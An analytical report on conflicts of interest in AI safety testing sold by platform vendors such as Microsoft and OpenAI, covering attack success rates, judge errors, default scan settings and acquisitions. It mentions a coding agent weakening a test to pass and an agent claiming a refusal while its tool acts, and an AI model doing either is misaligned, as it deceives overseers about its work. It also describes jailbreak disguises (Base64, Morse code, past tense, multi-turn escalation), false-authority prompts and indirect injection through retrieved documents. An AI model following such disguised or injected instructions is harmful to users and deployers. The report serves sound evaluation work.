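# Conflicts of interest when AI platform vendors also sell the safety testing tools

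## How AI safety testing is sold and where the conflict of interest lies

Companies usually test an AI system for harmful behaviour before they put it into use. They check, for example, whether a user can talk a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon, or whether an instruction hidden in an email can make an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools) send private files to a stranger. Security specialists call this red teaming, after military exercises in which one group plays the enemy. Doing this by hand is slow and expensive. In automated red teaming, software sends many hostile or tricky inputs to the system, records the replies and scores them.

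Most businesses that need such tests build on a model that another company made. A bank that wants a customer-service assistant will typically rent a model from its developer, such as OpenAI, or through a cloud service, such as Microsoft's or Amazon's. These platform vendors now offer testing tools on the same platforms, so a customer can rent the model, test it, and buy a filter for any problems the test finds, all from one supplier. Customers probably test more often when the tool is built into the platform than when they have to hire a consultant, but the arrangement also lets the supplier influence how safe its own product looks.

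### How an automated red-teaming run works

*Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) describes a typical starting point. A team has just shipped an internal chatbot that everyone likes, and then the security department asks whether anyone has checked if users can jailbreak it, meaning trick it into ignoring its safety rules.

The team first chooses whether to test the bare model or the whole application, including its guardrails. Guardrails are filters or rules, often sold separately, that block harmful inputs, outputs or actions. The chipmaker NVIDIA covers both targets in *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the guide to its free testing tool.

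*AI Red Teaming Agent*, Microsoft's guide to its tool of that name, lists four categories of harm for text: hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content. In November 2025 Microsoft (2025) added risks specific to agents, such as leaks of sensitive data.

The tool then assembles the attack set, usually by disguising requests from a stock of plainly harmful ones that a modern model will mostly refuse. In Microsoft's example, a model refuses to explain how to rob a bank when asked directly, but may answer when the characters in the question are reversed. Other disguises put the request into Morse code or the past tense, or spread it over several turns of conversation that each go a little further than the last.

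The tool sends all of this to the target, often more than once, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. By default, garak collects five replies per prompt. A judge then decides whether the attack succeeded in each reply. The judge may be a rule that looks for refusal phrases, a classifier (a smaller model trained to recognise harmful text), or a large language model with written instructions. Each family of attacks in garak comes with recommended judges, which run unless the user picks others.

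Finally the tool reports the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = successful attacks ÷ all attacks tried

Products often break this figure down by type of harm or attack, but the overall percentage is easier to present on a slide.

### How the settings change the score

Suppose a tester sends 200 direct requests, of which 2 succeed, and 200 disguised ones, of which 20 succeed. The attack success rate (ASR) is 22/400, or 5.5%. The tester then adds 600 weak variants, such as old tricks the model's developer fixed long ago, and all of them fail. The ASR falls to 22/1,000, or 2.2%, so the system looks more than twice as safe even though it hasn't changed. The separate success rates are 1% for direct requests, 10% for disguised ones and 0% for the weak variants. An attacker would care about the 10%.

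This dilution can happen without bad faith. A supplier who wants to cover many kinds of harm, attack, language and system has good reasons to add variants, and large numbers also help to sell the product. The security company Zscaler (2025) advertises more than 5,000 attack simulations, and NVIDIA more than 190 "probes". Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, credits the testing firm Dreadnode with more than 100 known attack methods, while Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists over 70 attack strategies and 600 "transforms" for the same firm. Each seller counts a different thing, and a buyer cannot tell from any of the totals how many of the attacks are hard.

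An attack's reported success rate also depends on how successes are counted. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) critiques a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher score came from drawing 392 replies to each harmful request, picking the most promising one and counting the request as a success if that reply was harmful. The lower score came from a single reply per request. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The researchers also sent undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older model from Meta. An earlier study had reported that 31% of these requests succeeded on one try. When the researchers tried each request 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more random, 83% succeeded at least once.

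Both rules are valid because they measure different things. But a real attacker can try again, so a tool that counts every reply separately, as garak does, may make a system look safe even though a patient attacker would break it.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge, which decides whether each reply counts as a success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges common in the research literature on the same replies from two Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all produced by one type of attack. A human annotator found that the attack succeeded at nearly the same rate on both models (4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% to Llama 3). The automated judges reported rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. A classifier from the research benchmark HarmBench rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), although the gap was not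 statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's moderation tool ranked the models the other way (3.5% against 7.7%), largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. It also missed many of the fake-news replies that the annotator had counted as harmful, because it has no category for misinformation.

The threshold for counting a reply as harmful also changed the result. With one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5, the attack success rate (ASR) was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as harmful and 1.3% when only a 5 did. The study is small (one annotator, English prompts, two old models), so the exact figures will not carry over to a commercial product, but it shows that a choice few customers look at can change which model appears safer.

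Using the same judge on every system does not remove the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues show why with a short formula. If α is the real success rate, the average measured rate is

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems are equally unsafe, with α at 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates nevertheless come out at 60% and 46%. This happens, for instance, if the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of harmless replies on one system, against 76% and 16% on the other. A false negative, meaning a harmful reply that the judge scores as safe, always makes the system look better. A model that judges replies from its own family may produce more of these, which would be one source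 of such uneven error.

The choice of target can matter more than any of this. A developer writing on Microsoft's community site ran the company's tool against a single application with three different models behind it. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, hosted on Microsoft's cloud, had an ASR of 0%. Two open models that the developer ran outside that cloud had ASRs of 2% and 12.5%. But Microsoft's cloud puts a content filter in front of the models it hosts, and the filter stopped many of the attacks before the model answered. The developer disclosed this and expected gpt-4o-mini to do just as well without the filter. But a reader who saw only the three percentages would take them for a comparison of models, when they partly reflect a filter that Microsoft sells.

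A system can also pass a small test by luck. Microsoft's *Task 01*, an exercise from a training workshop, has participants scan a system with 20 attack prompts and confirm that all 20 fail. This is reasonable for a lesson but weak evidence of safety, because a system on which one attack in ten succeeds would still pass about 12% of the time.

So whoever sets the defaults influences the number. Customers can change many of these settings, but a team that has never done red teaming, the kind that wants a ready-made test, has little basis for choosing others. Defaults can also carry over from earlier work. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm; 23 gave none, and most of the rest took theirs from earlier work or left the matter to the judge. Commercial products may inherit defaults in a similar way, since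 many companies have built products on NVIDIA's *garak* scanner, according to its website.

All of this weakens a passing result much more than a failing one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red teaming often serves only to show that a harmful behaviour is possible, which does not require measuring how often attacks succeed. Once someone has read a reply and confirmed that it is harmful, it does not matter who ran the test or how many other attacks failed.

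### Four interests, and what pulls the other way

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose judgment others rely on also stands to gain from a particular answer. Having one does not imply wrongdoing. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict in that company's lawsuit, however fair the judge may be, and courts have rules about this because outsiders cannot know the judge's motives. AI testing involves at least four separate interests, which do not all favor the same result.

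The most obvious conflict is that the tester may have built the model it tests. When OpenAI's testing tool examines OpenAI's model, a high ASR reflects badly on OpenAI's own product. A cloud company that hosts models from many developers has a more complicated interest. Microsoft suggests using its tool to pick the safest model for a given job, so the ASR can also steer customers between products on which Microsoft may earn very different amounts.

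The tester may also sell the remedy. Microsoft recommends its own content filters for systems in use in the same guide that explains its red-teaming tool. Zscaler sells automated red teaming, fixes and guardrails as parts of one product. Selling the remedy gives the seller a reason to find problems, which partly offsets the first interest, but mainly the problems its own filter can fix. A scan that tests heavily for coded slurs, followed by a filter that recognises them, will show a large improvement. If the problem is that an agent has access to files it should never see, the right advice may be to remove that access, which earns vendors little.

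A third interest is growth. Platform vendors charge largely by use, so a customer who postpones a launch by three months because of a bad test result costs the vendor three months of revenue. Microsoft presents its tool partly as a way around slow manual testing, which it describes as a bottleneck for organisations that want to adopt AI faster. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, made a similar pitch in November 2026 for a control that stops misbehaving agents. Otto reports that Kurtz argued that the surer a company is of being able to stop any agent, "the more agents it can put to work". There is nothing sinister in this pitch, since good controls do let companies adopt AI faster, but a vendor that earns more when customers use more AI has a reason to say its controls are good.

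The customer usually wants a pass too. The team that orders the test often has a launch date, and much of the harm from a weak test falls on other people, such as the user in distress who gets dangerous advice or the client whose records leak. Customers therefore have less reason to demand a rigorous test than buyers in many other markets, who suffer themselves when the goods are bad, and both vendor and customer can be content with an easy one. An outside testing firm also has a reason to keep its tests easy if it depends on repeat business from customers who like to pass, so changing the owner of the tool addresses only some of the conflicting interests.

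Vendors also face pressure to test honestly. If a system that a vendor certified fails in public, the vendor is embarrassed as both its maker and its tester. This pressure works only when someone can connect the failure to a gap in the test, and most customers keep their test reports private.

Liability creates the same incentive, although vendors limit their exposure to it. In its guide to the older version of its platform, Microsoft offers preview features without a service guarantee, advises against using them in production, and tells customers to review results because the scoring can be wrong. These warnings are fair, but they also leave much of the responsibility with the customer.

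The paper by Chouldechova and colleagues, who all listed Microsoft or Microsoft Research as their affiliation, is another sign that commercial interest does not determine everything a vendor does. A company intent on protecting a flattering metric would be unlikely to let its researchers publish such a thorough account of how the metric misleads.

These studies and product guides show that a vendor has plenty of room to tune a default to make its own models look safe, and that a customer who saw only the final percentage would not notice. They do not show that any vendor has done so.

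### The market in late 2026

A few years ago, customers who distrusted built-in tools could turn to a range of small testing firms, but many of them now belong to larger sellers. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, a widely used open-source testing tool. In April, the networking company Cisco announced that it planned to buy Galileo, which evaluates AI agents and blocks harmful outputs. That deal is complete, according to Lin's *Splunk Observability + Galileo*, on the site of Cisco's subsidiary Splunk. Zscaler bought the red-teaming firm SPLX in November 2025. A year later, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that it would acquire Dreadnode, for $95 million according to a Wall Street Journal report that Otto cites, and the monitoring company Fiddler, for $400 million. On 9 November 2026, Agent Security Index still listed the Dreadnode deal as not closed.

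| Seller | Testing tool | What else it sells | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI Red Teaming Agent | Cloud hosting, models, content filters | Built into its AI platform |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | Models, agent platform | Purchase announced March 2026; free open-source edition continues |
| Amazon | Evaluation service in Bedrock | Cloud hosting, models, guardrails | Built into its AI platform |
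| Google | Evaluation service in Google Cloud | Cloud hosting, models, guardrails | Built into its AI platform |
| NVIDIA | garak | AI chips and software | Free and open source |
| Cisco | Galileo | Networking, security, guardrails | Purchase complete |
| Zscaler | SPLX | Cloud security, guardrails | Bought November 2025 |
| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | Security software, controls for stopping agents | Agreement signed November 2026 |

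Unlike the first four buyers in the table, the last three (Cisco, Zscaler and CrowdStrike) mainly sell security and monitoring, so a bad result for a customer's chatbot seldom reflects on a model of theirs. Their conflict is mainly that they also sell the remedy for the problems their tests find. Gray Swan and Adversa AI, smaller firms that Agent Security Index lists as independent, have the same conflict because they sell protection alongside their tests. Customers can also use tools that are not tied to a commercial platform, such as Inspect, a free evaluation tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the university ETH Zurich's AgentDojo, which tests attacks on agents.

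Many of those who warn about these conflicts of interest also have something to sell. LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework* (July 2026) argues forcefully against built-in testing, then recommends LayerLens's own evaluation product, Stratix. Its central demand, that an evaluator's income should not depend on how well the tested model performs, is sensible. But LayerLens earns more when customers distrust the tools that come with their platform, and its account of the market is careless in a way that helps its case. LayerLens says in the opening summary that platform companies already own four of six major independent evaluation vendors, but it names only two there and later counts four of the six as still independent.

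## Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent: what the default scan covers and reports

Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent is part of Foundry, the cloud platform where the company's customers build AI applications. Microsoft released the tool as a public preview in April 2025 and added tests for agents that November. Its documentation shows what a customer gets without changing any settings.

Product documentation is good evidence of what a tool offers, which systems it accepts and how it behaves by default, but it can't show how often the judge is wrong or why Microsoft set a particular limit. It also goes out of date, and Microsoft may have lifted some of the limits described in the older documents. The fullest account of the tool's coverage is the December 2025 version of the main guide. The instructions for running scans from a customer's own computer date from July 2025, those for cloud scans from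 May 2026, and the guide to the older "classic" version of Foundry from June 2026. The newest statement, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026), dates from 18 November and presents red teaming as one part of a bundle called Microsoft Foundry Safety.

### Where the attacks and the scores come from

The tool has four parts. Microsoft supplies a collection of harmful requests, sorted by category. PyRIT, short for Python Risk Identification Tool, disguises them. A language model that Microsoft has tuned to play a hostile user generates further attacks, and Microsoft's Risk and Safety Evaluators judge the replies. Microsoft describes only PyRIT as open source.

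In *Safeguard your agents with AI Red Teaming Agent in Microsoft Foundry*, slides for a workshop at a Microsoft conference, Thigpen and Narasimhan (2025) explain why the company combined PyRIT with its separate evaluation service. Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024, and its own red team uses it. PyRIT users had to find their own harmful requests, and the tool came without an attacking model. The evaluation service had judges, but its attacks were unsophisticated.

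Microsoft keeps the attacking model inside Foundry so that nobody can use it for other purposes, according to a developer post on Microsoft's community site. That is sensible, since a model tuned to write attacks would also be useful to attackers. But it also prevents customers from examining the model or running it without a Microsoft account.

Microsoft (2025) said in its launch post that customers also pay for the scoring, based on how much they use the Risk and Safety Evaluations. Microsoft therefore earns money on each scan, whoever made the model being tested. This gives it a reason to encourage large scans and accept competitors' systems, which counters any temptation to keep the test short and easy.

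### Forty requests by default

Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* gives the default as ten requests in each of four categories (violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm), or 40 in all. The tool sends these requests undisguised unless the customer also picks attack strategies. Microsoft calls this "the most naive method" of attack and recommends it only as a first step. With ten requests per category, the results also depend heavily on chance. A system that complied with one violent request in ten would still show no failures in that category about 35% of the time.

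Customers can raise the number to 100 per category and add disguises. The tool applies every chosen strategy to every request, so

attacks sent = categories × requests per category × (1 + strategies)

Microsoft offers preset groups of strategies labelled easy, moderate and difficult. The easy group contains Morse code, reversed letters and Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. The moderate group rewrites the request in the past tense, and the difficult group does the same and then encodes the result in Base64. A customer who keeps the default number of requests and turns on all three groups sends 4 × 10 × (1 + 5) = 240 attacks.

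The "difficult" label overstates how hard the tested attack is. Microsoft defines difficult attacks as those that take significant resources and effort, such as access to a second AI model and knowledge of search algorithms. The scan tests only one combination under this label, and anyone can carry it out by putting a sentence into the past tense and pasting it into a free Base64 converter. A score of 0% for difficult attacks therefore means only that this combination failed.

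The full list of strategies is longer but similar. The December 2025 guide lists 24, and 18 of them only change how the text looks or is encoded. The more serious ones include Crescendo, which escalates over several conversation turns, and "indirect jailbreak", which hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Neither was on the July 2025 list.

Microsoft's scorecard breaks down the attack success rate (ASR) by category, difficulty and individual strategy, so customers can find an effective attack even when most others fail. For example, if past-tense requests succeeded 40% of the time and everything else failed, the overall ASR would be only 16/240, or 6.7%, but the breakdown by strategy would show the 40%.

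By December 2025 Microsoft listed ten harm categories, up from four. Three of the new categories apply to both models and agents: copyrighted material, insecure code and unfounded guesses about a person's characteristics. The other three apply only to agents. None of the ten is devoted to fraud, misinformation or help with hacking. The classic guide still listed only the original four in June 2026, and The AI Wire's *Microsoft makes Foundry Local generally available, extends AI Red Teaming Agent* (2026) reports that Microsoft's sample scan for models that run on a user's own device covers the same four.

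### What a local scan leaves in Microsoft's hands

Microsoft's basic content scan also works outside its own platform. A customer who runs the scan from its own computer can test almost any system that takes in and returns text, including an application on another company's cloud. At a 2025 conference, two Microsoft employees demonstrated the scan on a model running in Ollama, a program for running open models locally.

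In the on-device version, only the target runs locally. Microsoft's cloud still generates the attacks and scores the replies, as The AI Wire explains. Customers can supply their own harmful requests, but the July 2025 instructions require them to assign each request to one of the four default categories, because Microsoft's evaluators score only those. A bank that wrote test requests about money laundering would have no suitable category for them.

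A sample result in the same instructions shows how a judge can give the right score for a poor reason. The attack and the reply are both in Base64. The decoded attack is a question about what a certain file of meeting notes says about rape, and the model replies that it can't complete the request because it has no access to the file. The tool records the attack as failed and lists a detected refusal message as the reason. But nothing in the reply suggests that the model declined on safety grounds, and the same model might have answered if it had been connected to a company's documents. This single example doesn't show how often such cases occur.

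In its list of limitations, Microsoft warns customers that AI models do the scoring, that results can vary, and that "there's always a chance of false positives". It advises them to review results before fixing a problem. Microsoft doesn't mention false negatives in the list, either in the December 2025 guide or in the classic guide still online in June 2026. Customers who follow the advice will recheck failures, but it gives them no reason to reread replies that passed, even when the whole scan is clean, because those replies need no fix.

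This omission may be innocent. Developers complain about false alarms, but missed attacks usually go unnoticed, so a product team hears far more about false alarms. The omission also suits a company that earns more when customers launch sooner, and the page's wording fits both explanations. The guide gives no figures on how often the judge misses harmful replies, which would be more useful than another warning. A customer could roughly estimate this rate by connecting the local scan to a small program that returns replies already known to be harmful, then counting how many the judge passes.

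### How the agent tests work

The tool has to check what agents do as well as what they say. Microsoft therefore runs its agent tests only in its cloud, where it can provide a "minimally sandboxed" environment, one partly sealed off from real systems.

The test for leaks of sensitive data uses invented bank details, medical records and similar material. Microsoft (2025) describes mock versions of its own products, such as its search service and its store for passwords and keys, that supply this material to the agent on request. The tool then asks the agent for the data, either openly or under a pretext such as needing sample account numbers for a compliance check. Software scans the agent's output for text in the format of sensitive data and counts a match as a leak even if the agent invented the data. This method will catch an account number, but it could easily miss an agent telling a stranger,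 in ordinary words, that a client has been treated for depression.

The test for prohibited actions starts with a policy that Microsoft drafts. The policy lists actions the agent must never take, such as social scoring, and actions that need a person's approval, such as moving money or deleting files. The customer edits and confirms the policy, and the tool writes attacks to fit both the policy and the agent's tools. This gives the customer real control over what counts as a failure. Microsoft also urges customers to keep the default prohibitions that come from regulation, which at least somewhat discourages them from weakening the test.

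A third test, task adherence, checks whether the agent reached the user's goal, obeyed its rules and followed the right procedure. Any of these tests can also use indirect attacks, in which the user's question is harmless but a mock email or document that the agent retrieves contains a hostile instruction.

In December 2025 Microsoft described the tests for data leaks and prohibited actions as "single-turn" and English-only. Such tests don't cover an attacker who builds trust over several messages or writes in Polish. The leak test also excludes anything the agent remembers from earlier conversations or from training. The English-only limit doesn't apply to every scan, since a workshop, *M12 · Red Teaming*, runs the tool's local version in several languages.

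Microsoft's documentation leaves it unclear whether the single-turn limit applies to prohibited-actions scans. The guide listed the limit in December 2025, but *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*, from May 2026, includes sample code that sets one of these scans to five turns. The November 2025 announcement did too. Either the limit was out of date or the setting had no effect on these tests, and a customer would have to run a scan to find out.

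In the same sample code, the customer names a model to score task adherence. The code takes that name from a setting that Microsoft's November 2025 example uses for the agent's own model. A customer who combined the two examples would have a model grading its own work, which creates a risk of self-preference. Choosing another model would avoid this, but Microsoft doesn't suggest it in the instructions.

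Microsoft also acknowledges that it limits how aggressive the attacks are to avoid real damage, because it can't yet fully seal the test environment. Its mock tools can feed data to an agent but can't simulate the effects of an action. These are sound engineering reasons, but they mean that a pass shows resistance to milder attacks than a criminal might use.

### What the Cloud Security Alliance found in PyRIT

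The most detailed outside evaluation of any part of the product covers only PyRIT. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), published in June with the security community OWASP, assessed the toolkit against the 12 types of threat to AI agents in an earlier guide by the two groups. The evaluators installed PyRIT in an isolated environment and connected it to OpenAI's GPT-4 and to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. They scripted attacks such as telling the model that it had been promoted to administrator, or that it had earlier received permission to reveal passwords. Other AI models scored the replies as yes or no, or on a scale from 1 to 5.

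PyRIT did well at sending attacks and recording the responses. It could run attacks in large batches, adapt them over several turns, combine ways of disguising them and keep a full log so that they could be repeated exactly. The evaluators put its coverage at over 95% for core red-teaming work and 40% for checking what an agent does beyond its text replies. They don't show how they calculated these percentages, so the figures are best read as summary judgments.

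The main gap is that PyRIT can score an agent's text but can't observe its actions. *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a follow-up article from the Cloud Security Alliance, gives the example of an agent that announces it will disable the firewall. PyRIT can record and score that sentence, but it can't tell whether the agent then sent the command. An agent could also refuse a request in its reply while a tool carried it out. The evaluators found no support for tracking an agent's internal state or testing several agents at once, and no built-in way to detect behaviour drifting over a long task.

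Using PyRIT also requires expertise. It had no official library of attacks, and many established models refuse to write hostile prompts, so users had to spend time finding one that would. Microsoft's paid service provides both a library and a suitable model. Maintaining attacks and hosting a dangerous model both cost money, and charging for them is an ordinary way to fund open-source software, although a cynic might conclude that Microsoft keeps the free tool incomplete to sell the rest.

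The evaluation provides little evidence of PyRIT's accuracy. Nobody planted known weaknesses in a system and counted how many PyRIT found. The only numerical results show a model refusing 18 of 20 false-memory attacks and 19 of 20 requests to misuse tools. These look like sample figures, because they appear under the heading of expected output in a test plan whose next step is to carry out the tests. The table of capabilities rates PyRIT's batch testing as highly effective, but the basis given is that Microsoft, PyRIT's developer, has tested it at scale. PyRIT has also changed since the evaluation, as Agent Security Index lists a new version from September 2026.

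### Why the agent tests stop at Foundry

When Microsoft announced the agent tests, it promised "end-to-end risk coverage". A month later, its guide said the tests supported two types of agent hosted on Foundry and calls to tools from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It listed seven things as unsupported, including agents built outside Foundry, tools from outside Azure, functions written by the customer, and agents that operate a web browser or a whole computer. In May 2026, cloud scans still accepted only models and agents in Foundry, plus OpenAI models on Azure.

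A company choosing between an agent on Foundry and one on Amazon's platform can't run the agent tests on both. To run them at all, it has to build on Foundry.

There is a plausible technical explanation. The Cloud Security Alliance concluded that checking an agent's actions requires records from the system that runs it, and Microsoft has those records for agents on its own platform. Microsoft also has to build a mock version of every tool, so it makes sense to start with products whose behaviour it knows. The list of exclusions supports this explanation, because it includes workflow agents, one of Microsoft's own types of Foundry agent. Microsoft would be unlikely to exclude them deliberately if it were trying to steer customers to its platform.

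"Foundry only" still includes models from other companies. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that Anthropic's Claude models had become generally available on Foundry, so Microsoft's commercial interest here lies more in the platform than in any one model.

The technical explanation has weakened, however. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) previewed a way to collect records from agents built with any software framework and evaluate them in Foundry. It also released ASSERT, a free tool that turns a company's written policies into tests and works with several competing frameworks. Both are evidence against the idea that Microsoft wants to confine all safety testing to its own platform, but they also suggest that records from outside agents are no longer so hard to get. If Microsoft still limits the red-teaming tests to Foundry agents in a year or two, a commercial motive will be the more likely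 explanation, although building mock tools for other companies' products would still take work.

| | PyRIT alone | Local scan | Cloud scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Customer finds them | Microsoft's or customer's | Microsoft's, or written to fit a policy the customer approves |
| Judge | Customer chooses | Microsoft's | Mostly Microsoft's |
| Possible targets | Many, some with custom code | Almost any text application | Foundry, and OpenAI models on Azure |
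| Checks tool use | No | No | Yes, for Azure tools |
| Attacks visible in results | Yes | Yes | No |

### What the cloud report leaves out

The last row of the table matters most to anyone checking a result. According to the December 2025 guide, Microsoft removes the harmful inputs from the results of cloud scans so that developers and non-technical staff don't have to read them. But a local scan writes every attack and reply to a file, at least according to the July 2025 instructions.

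In the meeting notes example, a reviewer who saw only the model's apology for being unable to open a file couldn't tell whether the question was dangerous. Without a record of the attack, the customer also couldn't repeat it after a fix or send it to a competing product for comparison.

Agents are affected most. Their special tests run only in the cloud, so there is no local version with a complete record. When a scan targets an agent hosted on Foundry, Microsoft's agent service also neither logs the harmful data nor stores the conversation. This keeps harmful material out of the customer's ordinary records, but it also removes the most obvious way to recover the missing attacks.

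Microsoft's stated reason for hiding the text is credible. The company offers a point-and-click version of the tool so that non-technical staff can run scans, and some of them would otherwise open a compliance report and find graphic requests about suicide or sexual violence. But protecting them doesn't require hiding the text from everyone. Foundry already assigns users roles with different permissions, so Microsoft could show the text to trained reviewers and hide it from casual users.

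Whatever Microsoft's motive for leaving the requests out of the report, the customer has to trust the score without seeing them. Microsoft may want to stop competitors from copying a valuable collection of attacks, or to stop developers from training their systems to pass the known requests without becoming safer. But its local scan provides the requests it sends, so secrecy can't have been a high priority across the whole product. Concern for staff remains the most likely explanation.

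### Microsoft's remedies and the customer's responsibility

Microsoft's guide recommends the company's own content filters, its templates for safety instructions to the model and, for agents, Foundry's control panel. It doesn't mention competing filters, but a product manual normally wouldn't. The default scan suits the filters well, because a content filter can block all four kinds of text the scan looks for.

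Microsoft also offers a less proprietary remedy, the Agent Control Specification, which it published in June 2026 with partners including IBM and KPMG. It is an open standard for placing fixed checks on an agent's inputs, tools and outputs, and customers can apply it without moving their agents to Foundry.

Microsoft promises in its guide that customers can log and track findings in Foundry, "ensuring compliance and continuous risk mitigation". Further down the same page, in a notice about the list of prohibited actions, it calls the list illustrative and leaves customers "solely responsible" for obeying laws such as the EU's AI Act. It adds: "Use of this product doesn't guarantee compliance." The disclaimer is more accurate than the sales language, since no supplier can know every law that applies to a customer's agent.

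By November 2026 Microsoft was advertising guardrails to control agents, together with red teaming "to prove it holds" and a new compliance display to confirm that every control is in place. A scan that sends forty undisguised requests, or a few hundred in simple codes, can't prove that a guardrail holds.

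## OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo: an independent testing tool changes owner

Microsoft developed its red-teaming agent itself, so there is no independent version to compare it with. OpenAI bought a finished product. Before March 2026, Promptfoo had its own users, investors and documentation, and it treated OpenAI as one of dozens of model suppliers. Comparing the tool before and after the sale gives some idea of how a new owner affects a testing tool.

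### The tool before the sale

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. Webster had earlier led a language-model team at the chat service Discord. He noticed there that security tools were outdated, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies...*. Developers describe their application to Promptfoo in a configuration file, and the tool writes attacks tailored to that application. Developers also use it for ordinary quality checks, such as comparing several models on the same questions.

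Estimates of Promptfoo's popularity vary a lot. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, reported that more than 350,000 developers had used it, with 130,000 active each month, as had teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. The Next Web reported 125,000 developers and just over 30 Fortune 500 companies, or about 6% of the list. The lower figures may be older, but even they are large for a company of 23 people.

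SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Promptfoo had raised $23.6 million, most of it in July 2025. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* put the company's value at $86 million, while CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* put it at about $119 million. Both cited the data firm PitchBook. OpenAI didn't disclose what it paid.

The tool worked with competing models from early on. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* list support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as added in November 2025. The project's code page lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users.

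### What OpenAI and the founders promised

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a platform on which companies create and run AI agents. OpenAI planned to make automated red teaming a built-in feature of Frontier and to provide reports that would help customers document their tests for regulators and auditors.

OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source project but didn't mention competitors' models in its announcement. Promptfoo's two founders, who were about to start working for OpenAI, made the more valuable promise to maintain the project as a tool for "any AI model or application" and to keep supporting a diverse range of suppliers.

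OpenAI could also technically keep both promises while reserving its best new attacks for Frontier, as long as the free tool could still send messages to Claude. Neither promise sets a minimum period or gives users a remedy if OpenAI changes its mind.

The sale likely closed in mid-March. On 9 March, OpenAI and the founders both described it as subject to the usual closing conditions. A week later, a notice on the project's front page announced that Promptfoo had joined OpenAI, and by April the notice read "now part of OpenAI". These notices aren't a formal statement of completion.

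### The open project since March

The licence promise has held so far. A copy of the project from August 2026 still carried the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Development has also continued. NewReleases' *promptfoo/promptfoo 0.120.12* records a version from 12 January, two months before the announcement, and Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, lists version 0.121.13 on 28 May. The number of recorded changes rose from 8,187 in the April copy of the project to 8,699 in the August copy.

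The tests the developers added matter more than how often they changed the code. By July 2026, Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* listed 13 tests for coding agents, including whether an agent leaks passwords or weakens a test instead of fixing the faulty program. Another four tests cover dangers to teenagers. None of these tests appear in the highlights of the release notes up to January, so OpenAI probably published them after the purchase or inherited them nearly finished. OpenAI sells a coding agent, Codex, and could easily have left out the coding tests if it wanted to avoid embarrassing results.

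Promptfoo also still supports competitors' models, at least broadly. *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, an analysis from the investor-research site Sacra, lists Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Mistral among the suppliers that still work with the tool. Promptfoo has added detailed instructions for OpenAI's GPT-6 models, and a fair test of the founders' promise would be whether new Claude and Gemini models get equally careful treatment just as soon. Slow support would be inconvenient but wouldn't stop a determined user, because Promptfoo can test any system that accepts requests over the web.

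OpenAI has made itself more dependent on the open tool. In June OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its own service for testing models, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 30 November as the shutdown date. Customers who follow this advice move from a dashboard on OpenAI's platform to a program that they can run on their own computers against any company's model, which suggests that OpenAI is not set on locking customers in. The recommendation also gives OpenAI a practical reason to maintain the free tool.

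The free tool has a monthly limit on "probes", the requests sent to the target during a red-teaming run. Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier* puts the limit at 10,000. According to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*, probes count even when users supply their own models and pay for the computing themselves. Counting these probes is hard to justify as a way to cover Promptfoo's costs, but it is a common way to get heavy users to buy the enterprise edition.

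The weakest point is governance, because OpenAI and the founders announced no foundation, outside board or independent group of maintainers that could overrule OpenAI. In a post quoted by CRN, D'Angelo wrote that the team would "continue building inside OpenAI Frontier", so the people who maintain the neutral tool also work on OpenAI's commercial platform, and OpenAI decides how to divide their time between the two.

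Users have one protection, the MIT licence, which lets them copy the code and carry on without OpenAI. OpenAI can't withdraw that right for versions it has already published. But a copy of the code would not include everything that makes the tool work.

### An old default with a new meaning

Promptfoo's July 2026 instructions name an OpenAI model, GPT-5, as the default writer of attacks, and its *About the Grader*, from May, names the same model as the default judge. The new owner's influence does not explain the use of an OpenAI model to write attacks, because Promptfoo's full instructions from mid-2025, which begin with *Caching Configuration*, already name OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for that role.

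| Default setting | Mid-2025, before the sale | July 2026, after the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the attacks | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
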